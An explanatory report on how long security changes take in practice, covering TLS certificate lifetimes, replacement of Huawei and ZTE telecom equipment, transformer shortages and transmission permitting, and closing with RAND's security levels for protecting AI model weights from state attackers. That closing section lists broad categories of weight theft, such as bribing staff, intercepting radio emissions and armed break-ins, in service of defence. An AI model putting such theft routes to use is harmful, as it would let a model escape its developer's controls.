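Short certificate lifetimes also speed up later changes to the rules. Suppose researchers find a weakness in a method of signing certificates, and browser makers ban it in new ones. If renewal dates are spread evenly, a 398-day limit means half of all sites have moved to a safe method after 199 days and all have moved after 398. With a 47-day limit, half have moved after 24 days and all after 47. Owners cannot put off the change indefinitely, because a site whose certificate is never renewed stops working for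 its visitors. An emergency that cannot wait 47 days would still require revocation or a block in the browser.

### Why the schedule runs to 2029

Browser makers could enforce the 47-day limit with their next update, but site owners need more time. A company with 1,000 certificates whose staff take 20 minutes to renew each by hand would spend about 300 hours a year on some 920 renewals under the 398-day limit. Under the 47-day limit, it would spend about 2,600 hours on nearly 7,800 renewals. If staff forget one renewal in 500, the number of expired certificates would rise from about two a year to 15 or 16.

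The alternative is a program on the server that requests a new certificate, proves to the authority that it controls the web address, and installs the result. A standard called ACME lets such programs work with many authorities. Setting them up still takes a person who can find every certificate and change every system that uses one. McMaster University in Canada spent the year before the first step helping its faculties and departments switch.

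Another reason the ballot gives for the slow schedule is that nobody can predict everything a shorter certificate lifetime will break. The early steps are meant to expose such problems while the Forum can still change the later ones.

| Change | Time to availability | Time to deployment | Time to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting DigiNotar | about 1 day | hours | 7 days on Windows Vista and later |
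| Rejecting Symantec | 189 days of investigation and debate | 264 days to the first cut-off | 6 months to the last cut-off, plus several weeks |
| 47-day limit | 73 days from the start of formal discussion to the vote | 338 days to the first step | about 3 years and 3 months |

The 73 days leave out years of argument about earlier proposals. Coverage ends in June 2029, when the last 100-day certificates run out.

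### How the first step went

The limit on certificate validity fell to 200 days on schedule on 15 March 2026. DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, stopped issuing longer certificates on 24 February, according to its *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*.

The change did not affect existing certificates, so any trouble would come later. Another authority, Sectigo, called 30 September the "Day of Reckoning" in *Keeping an eye on the TLS clock*, because the first certificates issued under the new limit would then begin to expire. The outages since the change are hard to link clearly to it. Microsoft 365 failed for some customers on 31 August, apparently because of an expired certificate (Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026)), but that was too early for the new limit to be the cause. A mail certificate of the internet company No-IP expired on 17 October (Pingoru's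 *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com* (2026)), but it could have been issued under either the old limit or the new 200-day one.

Owners could also avoid the first cut in certificate lifetimes by renewing on 14 March 2026, for a certificate that lasts until mid-April 2027. Owners who still renew by hand had the most reason to do this. Those who did will go directly from 398-day certificates to 100-day ones, so spring 2027 will probably be a harder test than last autumn.

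Many organizations are not ready for 47-day certificates. In a Sectigo survey, 40% of IT leaders said that automation had prepared them for the change, while 61% automated half of their renewals or fewer (Zorz (2026), *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*). A DigiCert report puts the cost of a certificate failure at more than $250,000 in some cases (Pogorelec (2026), *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*). Both companies sell tools that automate renewal, so they benefit if customers worry about certificate failures.

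### Objections and replies

No authority voted against the ballot, but Stephen Davidson (2025), writing for DigiCert in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, called the debate "hotly contested". DigiCert's customers often ask whether they will pay for every extra certificate. He replies that they pay by the year, so renewing more often does not change the price. It does take more labour, however, and he expects renewal by hand to become impractical at the 100-day step.

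Large organisations have more serious difficulty with equipment that cannot renew its own certificates, and with links like those of the Dutch vehicle authority, where several parties have to change together. The ballot argues that owners should already be able to replace a certificate within a day, because the rules have always required authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some situations, but it concedes that many owners can't. For connections between known partners, a private authority that browsers do not need to trust is often a better solution, because the new limits apply only to publicly trusted certificates.

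Another option is to repair revocation instead. CircleID's *Vulnerability Windows and Exposure Costs* presents a Verisign Labs method for measuring the damage done by outdated revocation information and the benefit of faster updates. In its ballot, Apple treats revocation as a complement but argues that it depends on too many parties to be reliable alone.

Frequent renewal also makes websites more dependent on the authorities. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt, a large authority, stopped issuing certificates for several hours. Such an outage does little harm if programs renew early. A program that renews a 47-day certificate two weeks before it expires can keep the site's certificate valid through a two-week outage.

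### When the deadline is too short for the customers

In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had made a mistake when checking whether some customers controlled their web addresses. The Forum's rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. Some customers, including operators of critical services, could not replace theirs in time, so DigiCert gave them several more days. One customer obtained a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates.

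GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and certificates, had a similar problem in October 2026. An outsider noticed that some policy information in its certificates did not match its published documents. The company describes the fault in *GoDaddy*, an entry in Mozilla's public log of certificate authorities' mistakes. The rules allow five days to deal with such a fault.

GoDaddy began contacting customers on 14 October by email, text message and phone. By the deadline, late on 18 October, it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42% of the 404,607 it had counted. Less than six hours later the total was 227,422, according to Mozilla's *GoDaddy*, a second entry in the log. GoDaddy could revoke almost 57,000 certificates in one night, so it had probably been delaying revocations to give customers time to replace their certificates. By 22 October it had revoked 378,067 of the faulty certificates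 and the rest had expired, according to Antipov (2026) in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*.

Revoking certificates was quicker than replacing them. On 22 October the government of Gibraltar confirmed that the revocation had affected some of its websites and told citizens not to click past the warnings. That day, the software company Etail Solutions was still arranging a new certificate (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026).

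No attacker was involved in the GoDaddy case, and the revocation probably did more harm than the original mistake. Browser makers still have a reason to insist on fixed deadlines. If authorities could decide which of their mistakes matter, some would misjudge, as DigiNotar did in July 2011 when it believed it had its break-in under control.

Automated renewal would make such deadlines much easier to meet. Under an ACME extension that DigiCert supports, a server's program regularly checks with the authority when to renew, and the authority can tell it to renew immediately. A site using this extension could replace a faulty certificate before the authority revoked it, without anyone having to read an email.

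## Replacing installed hardware: Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks

Replacing the radio on a cell tower requires someone to climb the tower, whereas software can renew a website's certificate automatically. In March 2020 Congress set up a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to pay small phone and internet carriers for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. By June 2026, more than six years later, carriers had finished 53 of the 126 approved projects.

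### Why a software fix would not do

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and internet networks, provisionally named Huawei and ZTE as threats to national security in November 2019 and made the decision final on 30 June 2020. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the FCC found that the companies had substantial ties to the Chinese government and military, that Chinese law required them to help with spying, and that their equipment had known security flaws. It also cited the long-standing concern of Congress and the executive branch. A patch could fix the security flaws, but not the companies' ties to the Chinese state or their legal duty to help it spy.

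The patch would also have come from the company the FCC distrusted. Network equipment needs regular software updates, and whoever writes them can change what the equipment does. A government that controlled a supplier's updates could deliberately cause an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused by accident. A carrier that inspected one version of the software would have to inspect every later one too.

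The FCC's rule applies to everything a listed company makes, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. Carriers may not use money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service where it is expensive to provide, to buy, maintain, improve or modify this equipment (FCC, 2020). A rural carrier therefore cannot use the subsidy to pay for a security update to its Huawei radios.

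In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks, the central systems that direct traffic, but allowed its equipment at the edge, according to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*. The government abandoned this compromise in July. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had reported that new US sanctions on Huawei would make its 5G equipment less secure, according to IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*. Huawei has repeatedly denied that it poses a risk.

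### Five years to find the money

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law on 12 March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). Congress provided the first $1.9 billion that December. The FCC then hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to process applications and published a catalogue of typical costs. Carriers had to submit a detailed removal plan, a timeline and a cost estimate.

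On 15 July 2022 the FCC ruled on carriers' applications for reimbursement. It found $4.98 billion of their costs reasonable, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided. The law gave priority to carriers with up to two million customers, and the FCC allotted each of them 39.5% of its estimated costs. A carrier had a year to submit its first bill and a year from its first payment to finish the work.

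In May 2024 the FCC told Congress that nearly 40% of participants could not finish replacing their equipment without more government money (FCC, 2024). It had already granted 64 extensions, 52 at least partly because of the funding shortfall. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down their networks, which could have left some rural areas without a mobile internet provider.

Dividing the money evenly probably made this worse. A carrier that receives 39.5% of its budget may end up with a mix of old and new equipment that does not work well together, and it still has Chinese equipment. If the FCC had paid some carriers in full and made the others wait, it could have removed all the Chinese equipment from some networks, but the waiting carriers would have had no money.

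On 23 December 2024 a new law allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Additional Congressional Funding*. The FCC raised the small carriers' allocations to 100% in April 2025 and began paying on 8 May, which gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish replacing their equipment. Level 3, the one larger applicant, had received nothing in 2022 but this time received about 30% of its costs, and it has until May 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from a sale of radio frequencies.

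### How far the work had got by 2026

Carriers had finished 14 of the 126 projects by July 2024, nine of them in the preceding six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTCA Calls For Rip-and-Replace Funding*. The share of finished projects was therefore 4% after 18 months and 11% after two years. It reached 42% after almost four years, in June 2026, based on the count in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Progress was slowest at the start because even a well-run project takes years to finish, whereas software patching slows down once the quick cases are done.

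By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved invoices for $1.49 billion, or 30% of the estimated cost. The figure is low partly because invoices come after the work, but it also suggests that many of the finished projects were small.

The FCC's May 2026 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), gave 27 carriers with 65 unfinished projects more time, most of them until 8 November. Four other carriers got extensions in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). In September, four of the 27 got a second extension, the longest until 8 March 2027.

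Other manufacturers already sold suitable equipment, so time to availability was zero. Time to deployment was about 28 months for carriers that waited for funding, measured from the act to the first funding approval. Time to coverage was another 47 months for 42% of the projects.

The 42% understates the gain in security because a project counts as finished only when the carrier has removed, replaced and disposed of all the equipment. At least six of the 27 carriers had already removed all their Chinese equipment or stopped using it. Counting them brings the share to 47%.

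### One carrier's replacement, step by step

This example uses an imaginary carrier with 40 towers and 1,500 home internet customers. The durations are illustrative, but several are based on what real carriers told the FCC.

A carrier's engineers first list every Chinese radio, router and power unit, including the boxes in customers' homes. Then they design the new network and check that each tower can support the new antennas. After that, the carrier can apply for permits and order parts at the same time. Pine Telephone, a small carrier, waited eight to ten months for some of its orders.

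Viaero Wireless, which has 22 of the 126 projects, explained that a crew can't start work on a tower until every piece of equipment is at the site, so one late item can hold up the whole tower. Two crews that each finish one tower a week need about five months for 40 towers. Technicians can begin swapping the boxes in customers' homes as soon as the first towers are working.

Once the last tower has its new equipment, engineers drive around measuring the signal, adjust the network and test emergency calls. Only then can the carrier safely switch off the old network, remove the remaining old equipment and send it for destruction.

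| Step | Months needed | Has to wait for | Starts in month | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1 | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Design | 3 | inventory | 1 | 4 |
| Permits | 6 | design | 4 | 10 |
| Ordering and delivery | 8 | design | 4 | 12 |
| Tower work | 5 | permits and parts | 12 | 17 |
| Moving customers | 5 | first towers | 13 | 18 |
| Testing and tuning | 2 | all towers | 17 | 19 |
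| Last removals and disposal | 2 | tuning and all customers | 19 | 21 |

These steps would take 32 months if done one after another, but the carrier overlaps them and finishes in 21. Faster permits alone would save no time, because the crews would still be waiting for parts. Faster delivery would save up to two months, after which the crews would be waiting for permits. Two more crews would halve the time needed for tower work, but then the work in customers' homes would take longest unless the carrier also hired more technicians.

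Permits and winter could also delay the plan. Suppose 12 of the towers stand on federal or Tribal land. Union Telephone, which has 115 such sites, reported that permits for them typically take 15 months and have taken up to 51. With a 15-month wait, crews could start on those 12 towers only in month 19, and the project would end more than three months late. If month 19 fell in early winter, the project could end later still. TelAlaska's barges carry equipment to remote towers only from about May to September, so a carrier that misses a season there loses most of a year.

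Some real networks allow less overlap than this one. Point Broadband had to change the equipment at 1,500 customers' premises, which required the customers' cooperation, before it could replace the Huawei routers at its own sites. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time. It has to test the new software, fly test flights, get certification from the aviation authority and then switch the whole country over at once. In April 2026 it was still waiting for the final software.

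### What held carriers up

Lack of money was the main complaint until 2025, and 64% of carriers' progress reports in April 2024 mentioned it. Once the funds arrived, other obstacles became more prominent. The FCC's reports to Congress give the share of carriers that mentioned each one:

| Obstacle | Report of December 2025 | Report of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of parts | 17% | 35% |
| Labour | 9% | 15% |
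| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | not given here | 11% |

The jump in weather problems may partly reflect the season, since carriers filed the later reports at the end of March. They also had a reason to blame outside causes, because the law allows an extension only for delays that are not the carrier's fault. The FCC does check these claims, and in March 2026 it rejected two requests for lack of detail. One of those carriers, WorldCell, got its extension only after it explained which memory chips it was waiting for.

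Parts were scarce partly because of demand from AI data centres. Viaero blamed data centres for the shortage of the units that distribute power at a tower. Another carrier, NfinityLink, faced a wait of up to 12 months for new core network equipment, also because of data centres, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). Money does not always shorten such waits. When Northern Michigan University's supplier fell behind on steel for three towers, every other supplier offered a later date.

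Skilled labour was scarce too. Country Wireless still had to replace equipment on five towers in northern Wisconsin, whose owner allows only crews it has certified to work on them. The crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew, and the next one was not available until September. New Wave, in Illinois, had trouble finding crews because several federal broadband construction programmes were hiring them at the same time, which slowed the replacement work.

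Procedural requirements caused delays at both the start and the end of the work. A protected bird's nest at one of Pine Belt's towers kept crews away until autumn. A provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

### How much sooner with full funding

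The deadlines allow a rough estimate of how long the funding shortfall delayed the work. Most carriers still at work in May 2026 had until November, 18 months after the full payments began. If they needed all of that time and had achieved nothing with the earlier 39.5%, full funding in July 2022 would have let them finish in January 2024, 34 months sooner.

More likely, the early payments funded a proportionate share of the work. In that case the 18 months covered the remaining 60.5%, and the whole job takes 18 ÷ 0.605, or about 30 months. With full funding in 2022, carriers would have finished in January 2025, 22 months sooner. The gain might have been smaller because every carrier would have competed for parts and crews at once, but they would have avoided some of the later competition from data centres.

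Full funding would probably have saved two to three of the nearly seven years. The 28 months between the act and the first approvals would have remained, so the process would still have taken roughly four to five years. To avoid that delay too, the FCC would have needed its application rules, its cost catalogue and a fund in place before Congress decided to act. Even then, the physical work would have taken about two years.

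### The British deadline

In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported that BT and Vodafone had warned they needed at least five years. That is close to the estimate for a fully funded American programme. The minister responsible expected the restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT put its own cost at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

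The UK government made the deadline legally binding in 2022, with earlier dates for the most sensitive parts. It gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core because, after pandemic and supply delays, an earlier date could have caused outages for a few of them (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*). BT missed that later date, despite possible fines of up to 10% of revenue or £100,000 a day, but said it was still on course for 2027 (ISPreview, *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network*, 2024).

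Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is still true of BT and the others. In January 2026, Tarre reported in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that the work had taken longer than the industry expected. The regulator Ofcom collects progress figures from operators but passes them to the government, which decides whether the 35 companies under orders have complied. In spring 2026, Ofcom was asked for a list of breaches by the four big mobile operators and replied that it did not hold one (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

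## Strengthening the power grid: transformers and transmission lines

An electricity company that loses a large power transformer usually has to wait for a factory to design and build a new one, whereas a carrier that gave up its Huawei radios could buy others already on the market. In the spring of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer. New power lines can take far longer. SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, went into full service in June 2026, 18 years after its developers first applied to build it.

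Attackers can cut the power by damaging a few sites. The US Government Accountability Office's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) describes a December 2022 attack on two substations in North Carolina that left about 45,000 customers without electricity. A spare transformer can shorten such a blackout, and a second line can keep a city supplied when the first one fails.

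### What a large transformer does

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. It has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. The current in the first coil creates a magnetic field that keeps reversing, and the changing field produces a voltage in the second. If the second coil has 20 times as many turns as the first, it delivers 20 times the voltage and a twentieth of the current.

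Wires lose energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Sending the same power at 20 times the voltage takes one-twentieth of the current, which cuts the loss in the same wire to 1/400. Power stations generate electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts, so transformers called generator step-up units raise it to between 230 and 765 kilovolts for the long-distance lines. Other transformers lower it again near the customers. If the transformer at either end of a line is lost and there is no spare, the line is of little use.

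### From drawing to delivery

Engineers design a large transformer for the voltages, power and space required at one substation. Factories often build only one or two units of each design, according to Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process*. A presidential advisory council counted more than 80,000 types of transformer in the US power system, including the small ones on street poles, in a 2024 report cited by Utility Dive.

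After the buyer approves the drawings, the factory needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce the energy lost in the core. Only one US company makes it. Workers cut the steel into thin sheets and stack them into a core. Others wind the copper coils, largely by hand, and fit them around the core.

The paper and pressboard that insulate the coils hold 8 to 10% water by weight, according to the manufacturer Virginia Transformer, and water weakens the insulation. The factory therefore dries the whole assembly in a chamber. Workers then lower it into a steel tank and fill the tank with insulating oil before the paper can reabsorb moisture from the air. Finally, they test the transformer in a hall that reproduces grid conditions, according to AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer*. A unit that fails may have to come out of its tank for repair. The finished transformer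 can weigh hundreds of tons, and moving it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Extra money does little to speed up transformer winding, drying and testing within a year or two. A factory can't dry the paper insulation much faster without damaging it, and it can't hire experienced winders if none are available. Adding a second test hall or drying chamber is a separate construction project.

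### Two and a half years, mostly in a queue

Manufacturing accounts for less than half of the wait for a transformer. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, an article by Chopra and Boucher of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait in 2021 at about 50 weeks, which covered every step from design to testing. Those steps have changed little since, so most of the extra 78 weeks in 2025 must have been spent waiting for materials or a place on the production line.

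The 128-week figure comes from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025. For generator step-up units, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives 143 weeks, while press reports give 144. The law firm Foley was still quoting this survey in the second half of 2026. More recent figures are less systematic, but they don't suggest much shorter waits. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) put the average at 2.5 years in November, or about 130 weeks. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) and pv magazine both reported waits of up to four years for some units.

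| Period | Power transformers | Generator step-up units | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 7 to 14 months | not given | Fayyaz |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | not given separately | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | about 120 weeks on average; 80 to 210 for large units | 80 to 210 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 weeks | 148 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
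| March 2026 | well over 24 months; 36 to 48 for some units | not given | Fayyaz |
| November 2026 | about 130 weeks | not given separately | Climate Leadership Council |

Buyers can get transformers sooner by paying more, and some developers now pay a premium for a production slot before they have settled on a site. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University expects factories to serve the highest bidders first and wonders whether a small local utility can compete with a data-centre company. Paying more moves some buyers ahead of others but does not increase the number of transformers. The US government has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of others. Its effect is limited because about 80% of the large power transformers that Americans buy come from abroad,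 where the law does not bind the factories.

Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many factories, disputes that there is a shortage. He told the magazine POWER that he could deliver a standard substation unit within 12 to 14 months. In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, he blames the utilities, whose lists of approved suppliers keep other makers out. He has an interest in saying this, and his estimate excludes the time before the buyer approves the drawings. POWER also notes that utilities have legitimate reasons to be selective, such as testing and cybersecurity requirements. Still, if Tarver is even partly right, a utility could save a year at little cost by approving more suppliers before it needs them.

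### New factories

Manufacturers have responded with nearly $2 billion of investment in North American transformer plants since 2023. Siemens Energy expects to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, should become the country's largest producer of large power transformers by 2028. Hitachi Energy also plans a factory in Gallman, Mississippi, with construction starting in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). A company that decided to build a factory after a warning would therefore probably have no transformers to sell for more than two years.

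New plants need more steel, copper and skilled workers, all of which are scarce. They are also a financial risk because a transformer maker can need decades to recover its investment, as Chopra and Boucher explain. Existing manufacturers with full order books and high margins have little reason to take that risk. Utility Dive reported that the advisory council proposed a "virtual reserve" to reduce the risk, in which the government would promise to buy transformers if orders to domestic factories slowed.

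Forecasts differ on whether the shortage will end. *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports that Wood Mackenzie expected the shortfall in power transformers to shrink from 30% in 2025 to 5% by 2030. A study by Dvorkin and his colleague Boyu Yao, published in November 2026, projects that the country will run almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25% short if a trade dispute also cuts off materials. It projects enough transformers if demand grows only modestly.

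The difference depends largely on how many data centres companies build, since these could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment. A rapid advance in AI would probably increase demand for data centres, making transformers hardest to get just when utilities wanted more of them for protection.

### When the order has to go in

To have a new transformer working by 31 December 2028, a utility facing a 128-week wait must order it by 19 July 2026. A generator step-up unit, with a 144-week wait, had to be ordered by 29 March 2026, and a unit with a four-year wait by early January 2025.

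The next table adds 13 weeks for installation, which includes moving the transformer, refilling it with oil, connecting it and testing it on site. It also adds 26 weeks before the order for writing the specification, inviting bids and getting the spending approved. Both figures are illustrative assumptions.

| | 128 weeks | 144 weeks | 208 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest order, ignoring installation | 19 July 2026 | 29 March 2026 | 5 January 2025 |
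| Latest order, with installation | 19 April 2026 | 28 December 2025 | 6 October 2024 |
| Latest decision to buy | 19 October 2025 | 29 June 2025 | 7 April 2024 |

All of these dates have passed. An order placed at the start of December 2026 would arrive in May 2029 if it took 128 weeks, or in September 2029 if it took 144. On Tarver's figure of 14 months, a utility whose drawings were ready could wait until October 2027 to order.

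These calculations use average waits, and many orders take longer. A utility that needs to be fairly sure of meeting its deadline should plan for a wait closer to 210 weeks, the top of the 2024 range.

For a single substation, time to availability is about 128 weeks and time to deployment is about 13 weeks. Time to coverage depends on the number of sites. If a utility orders ten transformers and the factory finishes one a month, the tenth site gets its transformer nine months after the first.

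### Spares move the wait

A utility that already owns a suitable spare waited for it before the emergency, so after an attack it needs time only for transport and installation. In the example above, this restores the substation in 13 weeks instead of 141. Some utilities can cover part of those 13 weeks with a mobile substation on a flatbed trailer, although its transformer may differ considerably from the one it replaces.

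A large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million, and small utilities in particular may not be able to afford a spare that sits unused. Utilities can share spares instead. Suppose ten utilities each own 20 identical transformers, and each transformer has a 2% chance of failing in the time it takes to replace one. If every utility keeps one spare, there is a 46% chance that at least one utility will have more failures than spares. If they pool the same ten spares, the chance of having more failures than spares is below 0.3%.

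Two assumptions make this result too optimistic. First, it assumes that the transformers are interchangeable, but utilities rarely have 200 identical ones. Dvorkin and Yao recommend more standard designs so that one unit can replace another. Second, it assumes that failures are independent. An attacker who destroyed 15 transformers in a night would exhaust the pool at once, and five sites would have to join the queue for new ones.

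Members of the electricity industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell spare transformers to one another only if a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency. In 2017, the Department of Energy recommended that small utilities get help joining such programs, but six years later GAO found that the department had no plan to provide it.

Officials and industry representatives told GAO that a government stockpile of transformers could make the shortage worse. The government would order from the same factories as other buyers, and without standard designs it would have to guess which types to buy. This objection is strongest while factories are full. A stockpile begun in 2021, when the wait was 50 weeks, would have affected other buyers less and would now be protecting the grid.

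### Solar storms: two years or four

Utilities can protect some transformers without buying new ones. During a solar storm, charged particles from the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly changing currents through long power lines and into the transformers at their ends. These currents can magnetize a transformer's core so strongly that the transformer overheats and the voltage on the grid falls.

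TPL-007, the American reliability standard for geomagnetic storms, gives an official estimate of how much longer equipment takes than procedures. Grid owners and planners must study how their networks would cope with a severe storm of a kind expected about once a century. If a network would fail, they have a year to write a plan for fixing it. The plan must allow no more than two years for measures that need no new hardware, such as a procedure for switching off vulnerable lines when a storm is forecast, and no more than four years for hardware, such as devices that block the currents a storm induces.

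Regulators think hardware changes need about twice as long as new procedures, four years rather than two. These are limits, and a well-run utility may finish sooner. A new operating procedure probably takes months if the engineers have already done the study. The four-year limit has become harder to meet since federal regulators chose it in 2016. A utility replacing a vulnerable transformer would wait two and a half years for delivery at the 2025 average, and the longest waits reported in 2026 take up all four years. Utilities can ask for more time when the delay is outside their control.

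### SunZia: 18 years from application to service

SunZia carries power from a wind farm in central New Mexico to Arizona, and some of it continues to California. The line and the wind farm cost $11 billion (Reuters, *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*, 2026) and supply more than a million homes (Herschander, *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built*, 2026). The developers built the line to sell wind power, but a line meant to make the grid safer would have to go through the same steps.

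SunZia's developers applied in June 2008 to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land on the route, and hoped to open the first part of the line by 2013. In 2011 the Obama administration chose SunZia as one of seven lines for faster federal review. The military accepted the route that year on condition that part of it move north, but withdrew its support in 2012 because the line might interfere with missile tests. According to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, published by his office, the two sides agreed in 2014 to bury five miles of the line. The Bureau approved the project in January 2015.

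The company still could not start building, because New Mexico's utility regulator dismissed its application in 2018 for not saying precisely enough where the line would run. The company spent the next two years working out a new route with the military and conservation groups, and moved part of the line away from the missile range and the flight paths of sandhill cranes. The new route required a second federal review. According to the Federal Permitting Dashboard, the Bureau received the new application on 21 December 2020 and took its final action on 15 June 2023.

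| Phase | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First federal review | June 2008 to January 2015 | 79 |
| Land agreement, state refusal, new route | January 2015 to December 2020 | 71 |
| Second federal review | December 2020 to June 2023 | 30 |
| Preparing the site | June to September 2023 | 3 |
| Construction, testing and connection | September 2023 to June 2026 | 33 |

Permitting took 15 of the 18 years, and construction took less than three. Lawsuits added little time because they overlapped with construction. In January 2024 the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two non-profit groups sued over the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A judge refused to stop construction that April and dismissed the case in June. An appeals court revived it in May 2025, but the company kept building and first energized the line that year, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia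 Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). If a judge had halted the work at the start, the project could have taken years longer.

Time to availability, from the application to when the line first carried power, was therefore about 17 years. Testing the line and connecting the wind farm, which make up time to deployment and time to coverage, took at most another year and a half.

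### What faster permits could save

US permitting law has changed since the Bureau's last decision on SunZia. In February 2025 the White House withdrew the common rules for environmental reviews and left each agency to write its own. In May the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review must cover, which makes lawsuits like the one over SunZia harder to win. A law passed in July lets developers pay 125% of the expected cost of a full environmental review to get it finished within one year, instead of the usual two-year limit set in 2023.

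In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, which would cut the time for challenging a permit in court to 150 days. When Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, celebrated SunZia's opening in June 2026, he was still calling for a permitting system that approves or rejects projects faster (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *After Nearly Two Decades of Heinrich's Advocacy*).

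If SunZia's two federal reviews had taken a year each, the first would have been 67 months shorter and the second 18, cutting the project from 216 months to 131, or almost 11 years. But a deadline for federal reviews doesn't settle a dispute over missile tests or bind a state regulator. If the company had also found an acceptable route at the first attempt, it would have needed a single one-year review, three months to prepare the site and 33 months to build, or four years in all.

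A government could prepare for an emergency by approving routes for transmission lines in advance. Like stocking spare transformers, this would finish the slow part before any warning came. Construction would still take 33 months, and there would still be a wait for the transformers at each end unless someone had already ordered them.

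## Building data centres that can withstand state attackers

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) concluded that no company could yet protect an advanced model from the most determined foreign intelligence services. Such protection depends partly on walls and computer chips that take years to design and build. Some security engineers want AI companies to build these parts of their data centres now, before any warning comes, so that they can switch on full protection within six months if it becomes necessary.

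### Why the weights need protection

Someone who steals the weights of a model like Mythos escapes all the controls its developer applies on its own servers. Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

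The weights of a leading model are easier to guard than a company's other secrets because they fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorise a training method. Most staff never need to read the whole file, so the company can store the weights in a few places and let people use them only through controlled programs.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees, picking up radio signals that leak from computers, and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

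| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | not specified |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attempts | not specified |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | most standard operations by the leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Security Level 5 (SL5) requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most operations by state attackers. Even so, RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

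### What companies would have to start early

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) came out in March 2026 and covers only the measures that companies must plan years in advance. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses mainly on companies close to automating AI research, the point at which a fast takeoff might begin.

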